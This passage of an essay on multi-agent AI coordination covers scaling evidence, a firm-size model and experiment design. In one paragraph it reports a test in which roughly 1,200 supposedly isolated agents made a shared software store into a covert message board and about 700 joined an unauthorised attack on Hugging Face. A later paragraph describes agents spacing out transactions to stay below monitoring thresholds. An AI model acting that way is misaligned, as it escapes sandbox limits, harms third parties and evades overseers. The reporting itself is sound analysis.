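A company can let one agent reason for longer instead of adding more agents. Citing 2026 work by the philosopher Toby Ord, among others, Imas and colleagues claim that adding agents brings only about half as much gain.

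If adding agents helps half as much as giving a single agent more reasoning, matching the single agent's gain may take far more than twice as many agents. Suppose each tenfold increase in a single agent's reasoning raises a score by 10 points, and each tenfold increase in the number of agents raises it by 5. Matching the gain from ten times as much reasoning would then take a hundred times as many agents.

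Experiments on programming contests suggest the same. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model solved about 34 per cent of the problems in one attempt of some 60,000 tokens. With more tokens, it could either revise one solution repeatedly, checking it each time, or write several solutions separately and submit the one it rated highest. Revising was better at every budget, but the gains levelled off. The best results came from doing both, with 16 rounds of revision in each of up to 16 separate attempts. Separate attempts also finish sooner, which matters when a decision has a deadline.

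Splitting a task between stages can lower accuracy, and extra attempts only partly make up the loss. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compared single agents with two-stage agents that make a plan first. The single agents were more accurate and used far fewer tokens. Generating more candidate plans helped the two-stage agents, but the gains were small relative to the extra computing.

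However, there is some evidence that agents can do better by communicating than by voting. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that, with the same amount of computing, debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than a vote among separate answers on a set of difficult exam questions. Having models combine one another's answers scored 2.7 points higher than the vote. These comparisons don't show whether communication is better than having one agent think for longer.

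Team size matters too. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 100 copies of a fairly small model on each task. Ten teams of ten, scored only on the best team's result, beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested one.

Their explanation is that several small teams have more chances of getting a high score than one large team. Suppose a team of ten is equally likely to score 60 or 80, and a team of 100 always scores 75. The large team is better on average, but the chance that at least one of ten small teams scores 80 is 99.9 per cent. Picking the best attempt requires a program that can score them all, so this method would suit a delivery plan with a trusted simulator much better than a decision about where to build a plant.

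On the whole, these results modestly support the second view's claim that one system should handle the whole problem. But extra time to think can help specialist systems as well as general agents. A solver for truck routes, for example, finds better plans if it runs longer.

### What newer models change

Better models don't all have the same effect on whether several agents outperform one. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs and proves them correct, compared one agent working step by step with a team of agents that each took part of the problem. The team won by a wide margin with Gemini 3 but lost with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. Even then, the team showed signs of continued improvement on larger problems over hundreds of calls to the model.

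Kim and colleagues tested their predictions on newer models, where they held up reasonably well, but only for web research. If the 45 per cent rule is roughly right, better models could also shrink the gains from teamwork, since a newer model might handle the financial analysis well alone. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study from this year in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at a much lower cost.

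Training agents to work together may reduce coordination losses. Imas and colleagues report that in a September 2026 interview, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credited less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. They also report that OpenAI's researchers find that agents in training easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the job. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains agents on rewards for the whole group. Its tests include eight agents that never communicate, to separate the benefit of coordination from the benefit of having more agents.

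Agents have coordinated in much larger numbers without anyone asking them to. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their network resembles the unplanned ones in the patchwork AGI hypothesis and shows that hundreds of agents can act together. But the agents shared false beliefs about how the test would score them, and the attack doesn't show that 700 agents achieved more than ten would have.

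### Separating competence from coordination

The experiments measure how well particular teams do. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas and colleagues ask a more general question: what happens to a firm, of people or AI agents, as it grows? Their model separates competence, meaning skill at the work itself, from coordination, the ability to work with others. In the worked example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

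$$\frac{F}{m}=L\times e^{\varphi m/(1+m)}\times(1+m)^{y}\times\frac{1}{1+m}$$

The first factor, *L*, is the firm's competence. The second is the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly while the firm is small and levels off as it grows. The third is the benefit of building on colleagues' work, which depends on *y*, the workers' average coordination ability. The last is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues.

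As long as *y* is below 1, the third and fourth factors together pull output per worker down as the firm grows. The best size is where one more worker would add as much to that loss as to the benefit of dividing up the work. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives

$$m^*=\frac{\varphi}{1-y}-1$$

The paper sets φ at 1.75, which makes the best size 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1. That is 6 workers if *y* is 0.75 and 34 if *y* is 0.95. Doubling everyone's skill doubles a firm's output but leaves its best size unchanged, because skill doesn't appear in the formula.

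This table shows output per worker for a competence of 1.

| Coordination, *y* | 1 worker | 6 workers | 34 workers | 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 1.05 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 8.1 |

When *y* equals 1, the benefit of building on colleagues' work cancels the cost of divided attention. Output per worker then keeps rising towards about 5.75, so there is no best size. When *y* is above 1, output per worker rises without limit, and one giant firm beats any number of smaller ones as long as customers want everything it makes. Imas and colleagues call agents above this threshold "supercooperative". Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and in this model that route would be much easier above the threshold than below it.

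### Coders, writers and copies

The paper's example of coders and writers, all with a *y* of 0.75, shows how competence and coordination combine. A coder produces 3.6 units alone and 5.0 in a firm of six coders. In a firm of three coders and three writers, each person produces 13.8, because mixing the two raises the firm's competence from 1.8 to 5. Merging two such firms into one of twelve would lower output to 13.2 per person, since twelve is past the best size.

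That supports the first view's claim that specialists together can far exceed what any of them could do alone. The copies of an AI that scored 4 at both skills fell short of such a firm only because they coordinated no better than people. They could match the human firm's 13.8 by coordinating better, without improving at coding or writing. According to the formula, this would happen at a *y* of about 0.85, in firms of around 11. In one of the paper's scenarios, where a person and a copy cost the same, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at about that point.

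Imas and colleagues do not measure *y* for any person, company or AI system. They chose the formula to make the example concrete and call it "a little 'ad hoc'". They say their scenarios are not forecasts. A more general version of the model allows other formulas but still has a threshold between firms that lose productivity as they grow very large and firms that gain it. They say that whether AI will cross that threshold is a question for experiments.

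A measurement of *y* would have to be very precise to be useful. Raising *y* from 0.95 to 0.97 increases the best size from 34 to 57, and a small error near 1 could change the calculated best size of a firm from modest to unlimited. An AI system also probably doesn't have a single *y*. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a lead agent helped greatly in financial analysis and did great harm in Minecraft, so the same models seem to coordinate well or badly depending on the task.

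The model also counts units of output. More coders and writers can produce more software, but the gas company needs one good plan for the week. Having a thousand planners each produce a plan helps only if somebody can combine their plans or pick the best one.

AI might cross the threshold because its agents can be copies of one model. People forget things, lose detail when explaining their work, and have their own careers to consider. Copies share internal representations, can hand over all their working notes and can pursue the same goal. If this makes them much better at coordinating, it favours the second view, because copies of a general agent would have an advantage over five specialist programs from five suppliers.

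Using copies of one model hasn't been enough to prevent coordination losses so far. Most of the teams in Kim and colleagues' experiments consisted of such copies, and in Minecraft they still did much worse than a single agent. The agents' messages left out much of what each had worked out, so the experiments didn't test copies that shared everything. But sharing everything takes a lot of computation. If ten copies each write 10,000 tokens and read what all the others wrote, they read 900,000 tokens in total. By contrast, the two plants with a shared power supply needed to exchange only a price and two quantities in each round.

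## What a convincing demonstration would have to show

None of the experiments so far has compared a price rule, a team of experts and a general model as coordinators of the same specialist programs. That comparison would do the most to settle which kind of coordinator a company needs. It would have to cover difficult weeks as well as ordinary ones, because a coordinator that does well in stable conditions can fail as soon as they change.

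### Six abilities

Planning across domains takes at least six abilities. The tests in this table use a simulated version of the industrial gas company.

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Finding links that nobody has listed | Build a link into the simulation, leave it out of every document, and count both discoveries and false alarms |
| Formulating them | Check the coordinator's new constraints and prices with a hidden program |
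| Trading off several objectives | Make late deliveries count for more, and see whether the plan changes enough |
| Acting under delay | Lengthen delivery times and measure the extra cost |
| Recovering from disruption | Shut a plant without warning, and time the return to the best plan still possible |
| Taking on a new domain | Add a decision such as pricing, and count the hours of engineering it takes |

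The Texas freeze of 2021 shows why the first test matters. FERC found that most of the gas facilities it surveyed were neither registered as critical users of electricity nor otherwise protected from power cuts. A general model has probably read about that mistake, so the test needs a hidden link that is specific to the simulated company. It also needs pairs of decisions with no link between them, or a coordinator could pass by reporting a link every time.

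Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested trade-offs, delay and disruption on a smaller scale. They built 1,320 stock-ordering problems, some from invented patterns of demand and some from the clothing chain H&M's sales records. A standard ordering rule could place the orders itself, use a language model's forecasts, or recommend an order that the model was free to change. The model also tried ordering alone. These are the results with Gemini 3 Flash:

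| Who sets the order | Profit, all problems | Profit when a quarter of orders never arrive | Response to a change in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 44.5 | 15.4 | 12.7 points |
| Rule, with the model's forecasts | 50.1 | 21.8 | 10.5 points |
| Model, with the rule's advice | 53.8 | 38.5 | 6.9 points |
| Model alone | 49.4 | 35.3 | 2.8 points |

A profit of 100 would mean meeting all demand without ever having stock left over, which no method could be expected to achieve. The model helped most when orders went missing, because it could infer that a lost order wasn't coming, while the rule kept counting it as stock on its way. With a fixed delay of four periods, though, the model alone was well behind, and the best method used the model to forecast and the rule to place orders.

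The model was also poor at weighing sales against the cost of holding stock. The last column compares problems where a sale earns as much as it costs to hold a unit for one period with problems where a sale earns 19 times that cost. A good buyer should hold far more stock in the second kind. The rule had stock left over in 47 per cent of periods in the first kind and 60 per cent in the second. The model alone went from 74 to 76 per cent, so it hardly responded to the difference.

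A better rule could check for lost orders, so the comparison makes the language model look better than it should. Every problem also involved only one product, so there was nothing to coordinate.

### Changing only the coordinator

Baek and colleagues kept the ordering rule fixed and changed who had the final say. The deciding experiment would do the same with several linked decisions. The gas company's production, stock, routing and electricity programs would stay exactly as they are, and researchers would try four coordinators:

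- none, so each program takes the others' latest plans as given
- fixed rules or prices, which engineers set up beforehand and then leave alone
- a team of experienced planners, using the software the company already has
- a general model that can read documents, write constraints and run the programs.

All of them would need the same data and the same deadline. Matching their budgets is harder. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly penalise a team for having each member read the same instructions. The paper reports tokens read separately and enforces a token limit on every attempt, whereas Kim and colleagues matched average budgets, apparently without enforcing one. For the gas company, a limit on money would be fairer than one on tokens, since planners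 and prices don't use tokens.

The researchers should run the experiment on three versions of the company. In the stable version, engineers know all the links and nothing changes. In the changing version, a larger tank arrives partway through, or a new contract creates a link nobody has listed. In the divided version, the plants, trucks and customers belong to different owners, who keep their own profits and can misreport their costs. The three views disagree most about the changing and divided versions, but most published tests resemble the stable one.

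A fifth coordinator would be useful in the changing version, a narrow program that only searches the company's data for links between decisions. Without it, a win for the general model might only show that something has to look for links, which a specialist might also be able to do.

### The share of the gap closed

A saving of $1 million is impressive if the most anyone could save is $1.2 million, but less so if it is $10 million. A better measure compares the result with the separate and joint optima:

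$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{\text{system}-\text{separate}}{\text{joint}-\text{separate}}$$

When the two plants shared 10 units of power, an equal split earned 110 and the joint optimum earned 118. A coordinator whose plan earns 116 closes 75 per cent of that gap (6 of 8). If an expert team closes 80 per cent, the coordinator may still be useful, but it isn't superhuman.

The answer depends on which separate plan is chosen. If plant A had filled its own order first, the company would have earned 100, and the same 116 would close 89 per cent of the gap. Researchers should choose a good separate plan before the test and keep to it.

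For large problems, the joint optimum may be unknown. A ceiling on earnings can replace it, though this understates the share. With the ceiling of 119.1 from the third round of the price search, a plan that earns 116 scores 66 per cent.

A score above 100 per cent needs an explanation. An eleventh unit of power would add 5.5 to earnings, so a coordinator that bought one for 1.5 would earn 122 and score 150 per cent. A company would want this option, which the original problem left out, but a plan that broke a safety limit could get the same score.

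### How many runs it takes

AI agents' results vary from run to run, so a few lucky runs can make a poor coordinator look good. If the runs are independent and costs vary equally under both coordinators, each coordinator needs about this many runs:

$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{v}{d}\right)^2\approx 15.7\left(\frac{v}{d}\right)^2$$

Here *v* is the standard deviation of the cost as a share of its average, and *d* is the difference in cost that the test should detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

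The table applies this to the variation that *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* reports for the Beer Game. The last column uses Praxair's 2.4 per cent saving over a reasonable simpler method.

| Variation between runs | Runs per coordinator to detect a 10% difference | To detect a 2.4% difference |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (GPT-5 mini) | 318 | about 5,500 |
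| 26% (Qwen-3 4B) | 106 | about 1,840 |
| 13% (Qwen-3 4B after training) | 27 | about 460 |

With 30 runs per system, as in the Beer Game, and results that vary by 45 per cent between runs, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 33 per cent or more. That was enough to tell good language models from bad ones, but would not be enough to choose between two good coordinators.

Giving both coordinators the same sequence of demand usually reduces the number of runs needed, because neither can benefit from easier weeks. It wouldn't have helped in the Beer Game, where demand was the same in every run. Comparing the AI with a fixed rule helps more, because the rule always gives the same result on a given sequence and so needs only one run on it. The AI then needs 159 runs instead of 318.

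Averages can also hide disasters. If 106 runs pass without one, the true rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. For a company that makes a new plan every week, that would be about three disasters every two years.

### From the simulator to advice

A company that plans four weeks at a time would take more than 24 years to complete 318 plans, so most of these runs have to happen in a simulator. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* why simulation alone isn't enough. A shop's records don't show what customers would have bought after the shelf was empty, or whether they chose another product, came back later or gave up. The simulator has to be built on assumptions about this, and those assumptions can affect which ordering method looks best.

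The next step is a trial in which the AI sees live data and gives advice, while people still make the decisions. This is fairly safe, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the planners had followed the advice they rejected. To find out whether the advice helps at all, the company could show it to the planners only on randomly chosen days.

Baek and colleagues ran a similar test in a classroom, where 69 people played stock-ordering games. With only the rule's recommendation, they scored 46.6 on the same scale as before. When they could also see the language model's recommendation and its reasons, they scored 53.4. The model scored 48.2 when it decided alone, and 46.4 when it decided but people could give it guidance every four periods. People helped partly by catching the model's mistakes, such as failing to notice a lost order. An advice trial measures the planner and the AI together,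 so a good result doesn't show that the AI could manage without the planner.

Alibaba tested its stock-ordering network on past data and then in live operations. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the network first beat a rival training method on 55,000 ninety-day sequences from the company's records. Xie and colleagues then compared its live results in April 2025 with a calculation of what the old algorithm would have done. International products spent a day less in stock on average and domestic ones two days less, with no noticeable change in how often they ran out. Alibaba estimated that this reduced stock by 350 million yuan, out of an average of 5 billion, and saved about 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs.

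This is better evidence than a simulation of both methods, but the old algorithm's results were still calculated rather than observed. A later comparison with the previous year didn't rigorously control for other changes. JD.com began with a much smaller field experiment. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day trial of a new ordering model in September 2025, which compared two groups of products. By October, the model was managing 331 products.

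### Field trials and spillovers

Amazon tested its ordering network by randomly assigning products to the new system or the old one. This method works less well for testing a coordinator, because a coordinator manages what products or sites share.

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) gives an example from infrastructure. Researchers limited the data rate of part of the traffic on a very congested network, and their test showed no fall in congestion. The limit had reduced congestion, but the limited and unlimited traffic affected each other. Presumably both benefited because they shared the same lines. A company that relied on the test would have abandoned a limit that worked.

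Spillovers can also make a benefit look too large. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and Liskovich (2020) compared two trials of a fee change on the rental site Airbnb. The first trial assigned fees listing by listing. If one listing became more expensive, guests could book a similar one nearby, which widened the difference between the two fee groups. The second trial assigned each fee to whole clusters of similar listings. The researchers estimated that spillovers accounted for nearly a third of the effect in the first trial.

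The gas company could make the same mistake with two regions. If the new coordinator saves $10,000 in one region by hiring trucks that the other region needed, and the other region's costs rise by $6,000, the trial will show a difference of $16,000 even though the company is only $4,000 better off.

A switchback trial avoids this problem by turning the new coordinator on and off for the whole company. However, each period affects the next, because tanks that the new coordinator filled are still full when the old one takes over. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, show that with this carryover, a standard switchback has to run eight times as long to halve the error, rather than four times as long. Ignoring data from the start of each period, while the system settles, brings the figure back close to four.

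The direction of the bias depends on what the new system changes. Chen and colleagues consider products that share a warehouse. If the old forecasts are too low, better forecasts lead to larger orders. Some of the extra stock is left for the old system to sell after the switch, so a switchback tends to understate the benefit. Dividing the products at random tends to overstate it, because the products with larger orders take space from the rest. If the new forecasts are less erratic but no higher on average, a switchback usually overstates the benefit, while dividing a large number of products at random gives about the right answer.

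Switchbacks also provide less evidence than they seem to. A gas company that changed coordinators every four weeks would collect 8,736 hourly readings in a year but have only 13 periods to compare. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of observations alone doesn't show whether a trial can detect an effect. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of trials to measure how long carryover lasts, which would take even longer. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution where carryover is strong, regions interact in complex ways or switching is expensive, all of which are likely in a power grid.

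In a staggered trial, regions adopt the new coordinator at randomly chosen dates and keep it. Researchers compare the regions that have started with those still waiting. This design suits a general model whose plans teach the planners something, because they would still remember it if the model were turned off. But it needs many regions, far enough apart that they don't share trucks or customers. A national retailer might have enough regions, but the main Texas grid is a single system and can't be divided this way.

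### Signs of ability in a network

All these tests need someone to choose the specialists and the coordinator. Nobody does that for a network of agents that grows without a plan. Tomašev and colleagues define patchwork AGI by the tasks that agents can solve only together, and they suggest watching for three other signs of collective ability:

- the best groups manage increasingly complex tasks
- new partnerships between agents produce new kinds of ability more often
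- a stable, closely connected group forms within the network.

These signs are hard to observe. Whether one agent could have solved a task alone depends on how much help it gets, so a fair test would give it the whole group's tools and budget. A closely connected group may also not be capable, since agents that keep misunderstanding each other exchange a lot of messages too.

Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can be deleted, restarted or copied, which makes it hard to tell whether a group has lasted. Agents might also learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spacing out transactions, so the researchers recommend secret thresholds that change over time. Even then, there may be no clear moment when general ability arrives, so an observer might have to rely on trends. Their proposals are for a controlled market whose overseers can record what agents do. But if the agents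 belonged to a gas company, its suppliers and its customers, each company might see only its own part of the network.

### Results that would count against each view

If fixed rules and prices did well in the stable company but fell far behind the general model in the changing one, that would be evidence against the view that joined specialists are enough. For example, the rules might close 90 per cent of the gap before the new tank arrives and 30 per cent afterwards, while the general model stays near 80. The evidence would be stronger if engineers could not restore the rules' performance with an occasional update. Drexler could still call the general model a service, but there would be much less reason to expect a simple coordinator to be enough.

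To weaken the view that combining specialist systems takes a general agent, fixed rules or the narrow program that searches for links would have to perform about as well as the general model in the changing company. They would also have to handle a domain that the researchers added late, without much new engineering. The failure of one general model would be weaker evidence against that view, because a better model might succeed a few months later.

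The third view would be weaker if a system closed most of the gap in the divided company, where owners keep their costs private and can profit from misreporting them. Part of that view rests on a theorem, which no experiment can overturn. In the example of the spare tonne of oxygen, the best procedure without a subsidy closes 84 per cent of the gap between making no trades and making every worthwhile one. An AI coordinator could close 95 per cent only if it had worked out the owners' costs from other data, which would be a real success, or if the owners had not taken their chances to mislead it, which would be a flaw in the test.

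If the expert planners and the general model both closed about 60 per cent of the gap in the divided company, and both did much better when the same owners had to share their figures, the obstacle would be private information, which a more capable coordinator would be unlikely to remove.
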